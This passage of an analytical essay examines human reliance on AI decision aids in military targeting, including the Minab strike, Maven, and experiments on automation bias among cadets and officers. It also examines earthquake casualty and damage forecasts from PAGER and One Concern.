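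The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the data were outdated, but they said AI had played a larger part. According to them, some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the strike, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

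These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. A reviewer who skips a check because he thinks the software has done it has made a human error and has also relied too much on a machine. This would be an error of omission, although Maven may never have been designed to give the warning the staff expected. The evidence was also within reach, which Jovchevski and colleagues require for automation bias. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

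Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it is later and some of its sources took part in the investigation. But those sources described the expectations of "some" staff, and it is unclear whether any of those staff reviewed the Minab site. Over-reliance on Maven is therefore a plausible but unproven contributor to the strike.

### Would AI have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human analyst. Either a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The military already had computer vision software that could find changes by comparing old and new images pixel by pixel, but he says reviewers would normally have requested that comparison only after noticing something odd. A reviewer with an old image and an old label would have had no reason to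 request it. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, describes a later experiment in which the research institute Vals AI gave AI models high-resolution satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or list military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of the regular runs, so recent images alone did not prevent the error.

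However, the experiment tested general-purpose models, not Maven or the software the military uses to compare images. Asking the models for military targets next to a real base may also have led them to name too many buildings. Asking them to look for reasons not to attack might have produced better answers. To know whether AI would improve on human analysts, researchers would also need to give analysts the same images and count their mistakes.

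After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Its value will depend partly on how many false alarms it produces. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian sites, and the software flags four of them along with 5% of the real military targets (these rates are invented). Reviewers would have about 54 warnings to investigate, about 50 of them false. At half an hour each, that is 27 hours of work. A headquarters could easily find the time in peacetime, but in the last days before a large attack, a tired reviewer who had just dismissed 20 false alarms might also dismiss a correct warning about a school.

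### Speed and volume

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one fits the operation's aims. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had recently lost most of their staff, reviewed the Minab site.

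How much time reviewers had for each target is unclear because the number of reviewers is not public. Albergotti reports that people would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A single team checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours would have less than three minutes for each, while 20 teams splitting the work would have nearly an hour.

Faster planning does not have to weaken review, because staff could spend the saved hours checking the list. But the deadline also tightened before the attack on Iran. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Semafor that people might come to depend too much on the machine's output and cut short their own review. He was describing a general risk and did not say it had caused the strike on the school.

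Haste cannot explain the whole error. The database entry had been wrong for years, including long periods when there was no rush to go to war. The analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the remarks never reached the people who needed them. Another day of review in February 2026 would have helped only if somebody had used it to find a current image or search for the school online.

Critics of AI targeting took these concerns to a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. Minab supports this warning, though speed is only part of the reason. Five reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together miss only about 3% if they worked independently. If all five rely on the same wrong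 database entry, they can all fail to notice that a target is a school, however much time they have.

### Why missing records matter

The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that involved Maven's algorithms is classified. The Intercept says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Sometimes the military may not know either. The Pentagon has said it could not determine whether its forces used AI in a 2024 strike in Iraq.

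The Somali figures are consistent with Maven having either protected or endangered civilians. Before Maven, about 14% of strikes reportedly harmed civilians. If the looser rules doubled this share to 28%, but Maven halved it again in half of the strikes, the overall share would be 21%. It would also be 21% if the rules made no difference and Maven doubled the risk in half of the strikes. Both results fit the "more than 1 in 5" that Airwars found. A list of the strikes that used Maven would do much to distinguish between the two explanations, provided that officers did not mainly use it for unusually easy or difficult targets.

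Such a list would not help much with Iran, where Maven reportedly supported almost every strike, leaving few others to compare. The military would need to know how people used the system. Two officers might approve an attack on the same misidentified building. One studies a recent image and reaches the same wrong conclusion as the software. The other approves the target without looking at the image. If the system stores only a name, a time and an approval, no one could tell from the records that only the second officer deferred to the software.

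Researchers also need to know what happened to the people on the ground, but Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Its earlier public figures were far below those of outside monitors. Airwars lists five civilian deaths in Somalia that American forces have confirmed, compared with its own minimum of 91. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which Africa Command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The United States publicly acknowledged none for that year.

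The gaps conceal cases where officers trusted the software too little, as well as those where they trusted it too much. If an officer ignores a correct warning and civilians die, outsiders may never learn about the warning. There is usually no reason to investigate when an officer prevents deaths by overruling a bad recommendation.

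## Experiments on whether soldiers defer to AI advice

The public doesn't know how often officers in Gaza or Somalia rejected a machine's advice, or how often that advice was wrong. Researchers can measure both in an experiment, because they write the advice themselves and record every answer. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants sit at a computer for a few minutes and nobody dies if they make a mistake. Few researchers have tested soldiers or cadets this way, and those who have mostly found less deference than the anonymous Israeli officers described.

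### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had only 10 or 7 seconds to answer and one or more features were partly or fully hidden.

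In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

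Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions into a single score. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score switched after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a middling score and 16% for people with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check its advice.

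The "little knowledge" at which switching peaked was about average for the sample, so the people most inclined to follow the AI's advice were ordinary members of the public. The mean score was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it counts a participant who corrected a mistake after good advice the same as one who gave up a right answer after bad advice. An appendix partly separates these cases. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. Switching at random would give roughly half, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped participants judge when to follow the advice.

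Many participants had good reason to want advice, since they identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Those who got none right later switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, while those who got all five right switched in 18%. Participants switched most often for the human adviser when the researchers described both kinds of adviser as well tested, but they switched more for the AI when both were described as still in testing. They may have expected even an unfinished program to do better than a half-trained person.

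### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds and the civilians in 11.6%. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they did not (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to civilians, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds respectively. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advisers.

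The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the cadets' rate only to about 12%, so those rounds do not account for it. Cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups hardly depends on which set is correct.

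Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the testing label as a sign of good calibration. But the label was uninformative in this experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser with "extensive testing" was wrong about as often as one without. The cadets could not have known this, and outside an experiment a good test record is usually evidence of reliability. However, they trusted a claim about testing without seeing any results, and a company that wants to sell software to an army can easily make such a claim.

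To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, while both groups rejected right advice in about 45%. These percentages appear to be shares of all easier rounds in which the AI gave advice, right or wrong, because the totals (516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians) closely match the number of such rounds. In about half of those rounds, the advice was right, so participants could not have followed wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues restricted their statistical model to rounds with wrong advice, the rates of following it roughly doubled, to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

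Even these figures include rounds in which the wrong advice matched the participant's own mistake, leaving no different answer to switch to. The same problem affects the figures for rejecting right advice much more. If half of the advice was right, the published counts imply that participants "rejected" it about nine times in ten. That total almost certainly includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

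In practice, the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%. The bottom row of the table gives a rough correction, which assumes that each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as its answers in practice.

| Rounds counted | Cadets: switched to wrong advice | Civilians: switched to wrong advice | Cadets: did not switch to right advice | Civilians: did not switch to right advice |
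|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Only rounds where the advice was wrong (or right) | 8.3% | 18.2% | About 89% | About 90% |
| Only rounds where that advice also contradicted the first answer | About 10% | About 35% | About 50% | About 80% |

The real rounds were harder than practice, so the bottom row may make the cadets look better than they were. If only 60% of their first answers were right, they would have given way to wrong advice in about 13% of disagreements and rejected right advice in about 72%. The finding that cadets gave way to wrong advice less often than civilians holds after this correction and is probably stronger. The finding that both groups were equally averse to algorithms seems much less secure, since it may result from counting agreement as rejection. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying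 they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. The difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which many more people began using AI tools. The civilians also came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

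The experiment tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission like the one that may have contributed to the Minab strike. Cadets never had to notice an enemy aircraft that the system had not reported.

### Shooting decisions with AI labels

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in a simulation of decisions to shoot, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* in the Australian Army Journal. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner who protects colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. When a stranger appeared, the trainee had to decide whether to click on the person to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

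Some strangers carried a rifle or another gun, while others had only a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and the rest had no labels. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision.

The trainees had room to improve in the clips where a stranger held a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when he held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the trainees apparently did not use them. In the clips with a phone or a gun, trainees were right about 95% of the time,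 so the labels could add little.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because they had been told beforehand that labels could be wrong. They also suggest that people tend to trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar device. Neither explanation is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since a label that might be wrong is not obviously more reliable than a clear view of a man with a camera. A moderate effect could also have gone undetected because the sample was small, with fewer than 1,000 decisions divided among four statistical models.

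### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The study with the most direct bearing on Gaza, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts, and the researchers would see which they deferred to more.

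*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky's summary does not give the size of this difference. He adds that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but that its findings should be treated with caution because it is a single study.

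The claim about automation bias depends on what the term means. The study found lower approval for the system's recommendations than for the analyst's. This is good evidence against the worry, shared by many legal scholars, that officers will generally treat a machine as more objective than a person and rubber-stamp its recommendations.

People can prefer a human source and still rely on an AI system too much or too little. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes an analyst recommends and 60% of those a system recommends, but only half of the recommendations from either source are sound. The officers trust the system less than they trust the analyst, but they still approve more of its recommendations than they should. If 90% of the system's recommendations were sound, a 60% approval rate would be too low. To test for automation bias, an experiment must include recommendations that the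 experimenters know are wrong and enough evidence for a careful participant to recognize the errors.

Deference would be difficult to test when the decision depends on proportionality, because researchers cannot check the answer as they can when participants identify an aircraft in a picture. A participant may reject a high-casualty strike because of a sound moral judgement rather than distrust of the software.

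Among these experiments, only the Israeli study is known to have varied the expected harm to civilians. Participants in the aircraft experiments judged whether an object was friendly or hostile, and those in the Australian one judged whether a stranger was a threat. In the Israeli study, the intelligence about the target came from either a human or a machine. According to Shereshevsky, the study examined whether expected harm changed people's trust in that intelligence, not whether they would accept a wrong casualty forecast. Researchers could test acceptance of a wrong forecast directly by telling officers that a house holds two civilians, showing them footage of a dozen people going in, and comparing their decisions when the estimate comes from a person and when it comes from software.

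### What explanations changed

When Shandler and his colleagues gave participants more detailed information, the preference for the human source disappeared. The scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data, according to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support*, a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026). *Black Box Warfare* concludes that such explanations reduce aversion to AI advice and encourage people to think more carefully about the recommendation.

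Greater trust in a recommendation is an improvement only if it is warranted. A system might support a strike by reporting that a suspect's phone entered the house, that it has spent most nights there, and that it recently called another suspect. All three facts come from one phone, so if the suspect has given it to his brother, none of them shows that the suspect is inside. An officer could easily mistake them for three independent reasons to believe that he is. The explanation is more useful if it includes the fact that the evidence has a single source, or if it includes evidence against the strike, such as the arrival of another family.

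Evidence from other settings is mixed. Hood (2023), a monograph from the American National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI gave more explainable recommendations. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so explanations can improve people's work without making them like the system. Hood also found that people who considered themselves non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations for user interface settings when the AI presented them differently each time. This is concerning because varying the presentation does not make the advice more accurate.

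Kahn and colleagues, citing a review of the research, write that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designers of a targeting system could apply this advice by having an officer record how many people seem to be in a building before the system displays its own estimate. The officer would then have an independent judgement to compare with the system's figure, but only if they had another source of information about the building.

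### Why soldiers' accounts differ

The accounts from Gaza, by contrast, seem to show officers deferring to AI advice. Officers told +972 about target approvals that took about 20 seconds. Serhan's Time article *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* (2024) also reports that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggest targets.

The experiments and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because they describe different conditions. One difference is how much other evidence the reviewer had. Kahn and colleagues deliberately measured errors in rounds where the participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and the Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands. An officer looking at a name from Lavender or an occupancy estimate had no comparable evidence unless he asked for more intelligence. People who trusted what they saw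 in an experiment may therefore defer to the machine when they have no other evidence.

The experiments were also too short for complacency to develop. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and about half the advice was wrong, so an attentive cadet would soon have come across an obvious mistake. Operators of a real system may go days without seeing one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Advice that is wrong half the time is therefore a poor test of how much an officer might come to trust a system that his unit believes is 90% accurate.

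Fatigue probably widens the gap. Judging ten aircraft or 12 short clips does not exhaust anyone, but an officer in a war may have to review targets night after night. None of these experiments tested people at the end of a long shift, so they cannot show how much fatigue contributed in Gaza. The earlier finding that tired, overloaded people missed more of an automated system's failures gives some reason to think fatigue mattered there.

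Higher stakes could make people either more or less willing to approve a strike that a machine recommends. In the Israeli study, participants became more reluctant to rely on the machine when the imagined strike would harm more civilians, and an officer deciding whether to kill real people might be even more careful. But the reader of *Black Box Warfare* who commented on Schneier's blog also reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Vengeful feelings were presumably stronger in the weeks after 7 October than in a survey. They would tend to raise approvals whether software or a person made the recommendation, so an outsider could mistake anger for deference to the machine.

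Orders may explain more than any of these psychological differences. Participants in the experiments were free to disagree, and no superior demanded more targets or told them to adopt a system's lists wholesale. Kahn and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who made that decision are at fault rather than a biased operator. They suggest researchers could test this with teams.

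In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. They base this on the Washington Post's investigation, which found some hurried checks as well as long ones. The footnote is more convincing as an argument about who was responsible than as a reason to dismiss the officers' accounts of hurried checks.

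The Israeli participants and the officers who spoke to reporters may not represent the people who reviewed targets in Gaza. Another reader of Schneier's blog asked whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Someone who has just read about the risks of AI targeting may want to appear careful. Reporters are more likely to hear from officers who are troubled by what happened, and an officer who rejected a bad recommendation has less to tell them.

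Participants in the experiments also knew whether their adviser was an AI or a person, but the intelligence reports that commanders received in Gaza reportedly did not include this information. The aversion in the Israeli study might therefore protect civilians only where a military labels its sources.

Even if officers are more sceptical of each machine recommendation, they may approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets but only half of the system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the analysts and 25 a day with the system, which would exceed the analysts' annual total within four days.

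Shereshevsky considers rapid target generation by AI a more profound danger than automation bias. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often refrained partly because they could not find or strike everything. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that rapid target generation removes that practical limit and could allow much greater destruction even if every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether a military fighting a bitter urban war would have caused much less destruction without such systems. Experiments that ask one person to judge one recommendation at a time cannot settle that question.

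## Earthquake death and damage forecasts

Earthquake scientists publish casualty forecasts alongside the eventual death toll, which militaries rarely do. Outsiders can therefore check a loss estimate, a forecast of the deaths and damage from a disaster, much more easily than a collateral damage estimate. PAGER (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response), a free public service of the US Geological Survey (USGS), uses a statistical model to forecast a range of deaths for a whole earthquake. One Concern, a company founded at Stanford University, instead used machine learning to predict damage block by block and sold its forecasts to cities.

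### From a shaking map to a number of deaths

PAGER issues an alert within about 20 minutes of an earthquake, according to the USGS presentation *PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, 2026). Without a forecast, governments may take days or weeks to grasp the scale of a large disaster. *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach* (Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne, 2009) describes the model behind PAGER's death forecasts.

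The first step is a map of how strongly the ground shook in each place, on a scale of intensity that runs up to X (10). This is different from magnitude, which describes the size of the earthquake itself, since a huge earthquake under an empty desert may kill nobody. The software lays the map over a population database and counts the people at each intensity from V to X, in half steps. It then multiplies each count by a fatality rate for the country and adds up the results:

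expected deaths = sum over all intensities of (people exposed × fatality rate)

fatality rate at intensity S = Φ[ln(S ÷ θ) ÷ β]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a share between 0 and 1. The country's parameters are θ, the intensity at which half the people exposed would die, and β, which controls how quickly the death rate rises as shaking gets stronger. This S-shaped curve is called a lognormal curve.

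For Turkey, the published values are θ = 10.97 and β = 0.10. At intensity IX, 9 ÷ 10.97 is 0.82, and its natural logarithm is −0.198. Dividing by 0.10 gives −1.98, and Φ(−1.98) is 0.024, or about one death for every 42 people. The 1999 Kocaeli earthquake exposed about 572,400 people to intensity IX or more. Treating them all as exposed to exactly IX gives about 13,700 deaths, compared with 17,439 recorded. This shortcut leaves out people at lower intensities and applies too low a rate to people at intensity X. Kocaeli was also one of the earthquakes the researchers used to fit the curve, so this example illustrates the formula but does not test it.

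The curve is very steep. At intensity VIII, the Turkish rate is only about one in 1,000. If the shaking map puts a city at IX when the true intensity is 8.5, the forecast for that city will be more than four times too high. Early forecasts therefore depend heavily on the first map, which scientists draw before they have much data.

The rates also differ greatly between countries. If 100,000 people experienced intensity IX, the published rates would predict about 25,000 deaths in Pakistan, 2,600 in Turkey, 300 in Japan and 26 in Chile. Most of this difference presumably comes from how people build their houses, but the model is based on how many people died in earlier earthquakes and contains no information about individual buildings.

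### Fitting a curve to few disasters

Jaiswal and colleagues chose each country's parameters so that the formula would reproduce the deaths in earthquakes since 1973 as closely as possible. When they minimised the squared error in the number of deaths, the largest disasters dominated the fit, and the model for India estimated about 1,000 deaths for an earthquake that had killed nobody. When they instead minimised the error in proportion to the death toll, the model handled small earthquakes better but underestimated the deaths in large ones. They settled on a combination of the two measures.

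Only 30 countries had the four or more fatal earthquakes needed for a model of their own. The researchers grouped the rest with countries that had similar buildings, climates and levels of development. Myanmar's rate comes from 44 earthquakes in a group that also includes India, Nepal and Bangladesh. The researchers describe this grouping as preliminary.

The model estimates only deaths from shaking, not those from tsunamis, landslides or fires. It also doesn't account for the time of day, although schools are usually empty at night and apartment buildings are usually full.

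### Ranges, colours and responses

PAGER's developers compared their formula's estimates with the recorded death tolls of past earthquakes and used the typical error to calculate a probability for each range of deaths. The alert shows these probabilities on a bar chart, with a colour based on the middle estimate. PAGER also estimates the cost of the damage and gives it a colour, and the alert's overall colour is the more severe of the two.

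| Colour | Estimated deaths | Estimated damage | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None | Under $1 million | Little or none |
| Yellow | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Local or regional |
| Orange | 100 to 999 | $100 million to $1 billion | National |
| Red | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more | International |

According to USGS's *PAGER* (2010), the last column describes the response that past earthquakes of that size received. A red alert is therefore not an order to send help. Jaiswal says the alerts guide the US State Department's immediate response and inform other national and international agencies. They also support search-and-rescue deployments and exercise planning.

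A colour has the same weakness as a casualty cut-off, but the probabilities make up for much of it. Suppose the middle estimate is 500 deaths, which gives an orange alert. With the typical errors that Jaiswal and colleagues published for Turkey and for Myanmar's group, the chances would be roughly:

| | Fewer than 100 deaths | 100 to 1,000 deaths | More than 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 14% | 53% | 32% |
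| Myanmar | 25% | 37% | 39% |

In Myanmar, a toll in the red range would be slightly more likely than one in the orange range, even though the alert was orange. An official who saw only the colour might wait for a national request before preparing an international team, whereas the bar chart would give them good reason to put the team on standby at once. Deaths can also exceed the green range after a green alert. In an early illustration by the developers, an earthquake with a middle estimate of zero deaths still had a 36% chance of a yellow-level toll.

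These ranges are often so wide that people reduce them to a single figure. "Between 100 and 100,000 dead" works poorly as a headline, and a minister may reasonably ask for the most likely number. But reporting only "500" leaves out the information that distinguishes the Turkish case from the one in Myanmar.

### Comparing the forecasts with the tolls

Jaiswal credits PAGER with 95% accuracy, mainly in separating earthquakes that do little or no harm from those that matter. This figure gives little idea of how far to trust an orange or red alert, because nearly 96% of the alerts from September 2010 to December 2025 were green (10,063 of 10,513). If almost all of those were correct, a program that labelled every earthquake green would be about as accurate and would miss every disaster. PAGER's sorting is still useful because it lets duty officers ignore most of the roughly 650 earthquakes it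 assesses each year.

There were only 72 orange and 45 red PAGER alerts, 117 in total. The most informative test would measure how often the toll fell in a range that PAGER had given, say, a 30% chance. If the probabilities are sound, this should happen about 30% of the time. The test should use the first alert for each earthquake, because rescuers have to act on that one and the final version includes later data.

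In an early test, Jaiswal and colleagues ran the model on earthquakes from the first half of 2008 that they had not used to fit it. It correctly estimated zero deaths for more than 77% of the smaller earthquakes that killed nobody. It estimated 51,000 deaths for the Sichuan earthquake in China, where the confirmed toll was nearly 70,000. The researchers expected future estimates to be off by a factor of about three to ten on average.

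The earthquake of 6 February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and thousands more in Syria. PAGER correctly rated it red, but the red category has no upper limit and would also have been correct for 2,000 deaths. The rating was most useful in the first hours. According to Jaiswal's timeline, the Turkish disaster agency made its first statement after 13 minutes, and the government declared its highest level of alert, which called for international help, after about 86 minutes. About a day after the earthquake, the authorities had confirmed 1,651 deaths, around 3% of the eventual Turkish toll, so a foreign government that relied on this count would have greatly underestimated the disaster. An early body count depends partly on how many buildings rescuers have managed to search, even though it looks more solid than a computed forecast.

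In Myanmar, the error went the other way. After the earthquake of 28 March 2025, PAGER's early estimate was that more than 10,000 people had probably died. Several weeks later, the military government's count was still below 4,000, though a civil war made counting difficult and the true toll may well be higher. Given the typical error published for Myanmar's group, the toll should be at most a third of the middle estimate in nearly one in three earthquakes. A miss of this size is therefore consistent with the model's published uncertainty. Because that uncertainty is so wide, a single earthquake can hardly ever prove such a forecast wrong, which is another reason to test many forecasts together.

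PAGER also gives a rescue coordinator only limited help in choosing between towns, because its main death forecast covers the whole earthquake. The USGS is developing a successor, PAGER 2.0, that would use information about building types and break losses down by district. The prototype takes about three hours and would run only for alerts of orange or higher. Under Jaiswal's schedule, PAGER 2.0 would launch in late 2027.

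### One Concern's block-by-block forecasts

One Concern was already offering American cities far more detail than that in 2017, when it raised $20 million from investors. Its software combined information on buildings, soil and other factors to predict damage to each block. According to Michigan Public (2018), the software compared its predictions with data from past earthquakes and revised its models accordingly. It could also take in data during an earthquake. Gregory Deierlein, a Stanford earthquake engineer who had consulted for the company, said that scientists used to need years after an earthquake to produce a new model, but that the company's exact methods were opaque.

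In NPR's *Betting On Artificial Intelligence To Guide Earthquake Response* (2018), a fire chief named Ghiorso said that after an earthquake he had to guess which parts of his 32-square-mile district were worst hit and then drive around to look. He expected the software to give him a good idea of where the damage was within 15 minutes. "They're putting science behind it, so I'm very confident," he said, although he had not yet used it in a real earthquake.

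Michael Dayton of San Francisco's emergency management department told Time that older software showed responders only a "big red blob". The new forecasts were supposed to let them start searching in the areas most likely to be worst hit, instead of answering emergency calls in the order they arrived. This could save lives, since the worst-hit streets may have no working phones. But if the map wrongly left a street blank, people trapped there might wait longer even after reaching an operator.

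In August 2019 the New York Times published an investigation of the company by Sheri Fink. Mind Matters' *It's Hard To Estimate Highly Improbable Things Like Earthquakes* (2020), an article by the economist Gary Smith, summarises the main findings. In a test simulation for Seattle, the program left out a large Costco warehouse because it relied mainly on residential data. When the company revised the program to include the warehouse, the University of Washington disappeared from the simulation. The damage predictions changed dramatically with each new version. Seattle had doubts about the program's cost and reliability, and San Francisco was ending its contract.

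The missing buildings would have mattered most during the day. Crews using a map based on where people live would go to residential streets at two in the afternoon, when many residents would be in shops, offices and lecture halls. City staff could easily notice a missing warehouse or university because they knew it was there, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that the predicted damage to an ordinary block was 40% when it should have been 10%. The changes between versions were the best available clue to such errors. If a block goes from light to heavy damage because a programmer added shops elsewhere, neither prediction deserves much confidence.

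Smith blames a lack of data. Machine learning needs many examples, but very few large earthquakes have struck cities like San Francisco or Seattle. He asks how much anyone can learn about a four-storey San Francisco apartment building from 1950 by studying the damage to a one-storey Indonesian house from 1990. He compares this to training for the board game Go by playing a dozen games of tic-tac-toe.

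PAGER's developers had the same problem, though they attempted much less. They fitted only two parameters to each country or group of countries, and they still could not fit the United States on its own. Their first fatality rate for the United States outside California was one death per 12,470 people at intensity IX, which was based on expert judgement. Their next version pooled American earthquakes with those of Mexico, Canada and Australia and gave one death per 23,400. If a change of method can nearly halve the forecast for a whole country, a forecast for one block in Seattle must be far less certain. As with the phone data in Gaza, the total may be roughly right even if the figure for a particular place is badly wrong.

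None of this proves that One Concern's maps were worse than the fire chief's guesses. To find out, the company could have forecast the damage from a past earthquake, using only information available at the time, and compared its errors with those in experienced local officers' guesses. Fast Company magazine, which had earlier written favourably about One Concern, said in a follow-up quoted by Mind Matters that the company's early success was "built on misleading claims and sleek design" and that the company could be putting lives at risk.

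*Should We Fear What Technology Can Deliver?* (Holdeman, 2019), a column for emergency managers, warned of the opposite mistake, predicting that some of them would read the investigation and "find comfort in avoiding the subject and investment altogether". San Francisco's decision to leave was not in itself algorithm aversion, because nobody had shown that the software was at least as reliable as the alternatives. Refusing to look at PAGER because a university was missing from One Concern's map would be a better example.

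One Concern's forecasts could still be useful before a disaster. San Francisco used them to plan drills, according to BloombergQuint's *AI Startups Promise to Help Disaster Relief and Evacuation*. A drill scenario only has to be plausible, and a city can repeat the drill with a different one. A former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency who worked with the company argued in InsuranceNewsNet's *Former FEMA Admin.: AI Can Marry Urban Planning and Disaster Response* (2019) that such products were viable only if companies sold them to governments as tools for building resilience, rather than to responders. One Concern later turned towards selling risk analysis to businesses and insurers.

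### Reading damage from satellite images

Software can also provide street-level detail by looking for existing damage in satellite images, rather than predicting damage from the shaking. A Planet Labs satellite photographed Mandalay the morning after the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran a machine-learning model on the image. The model classed 515 buildings as 80% to 100% damaged and another 1,524 as 20% to 80% damaged.

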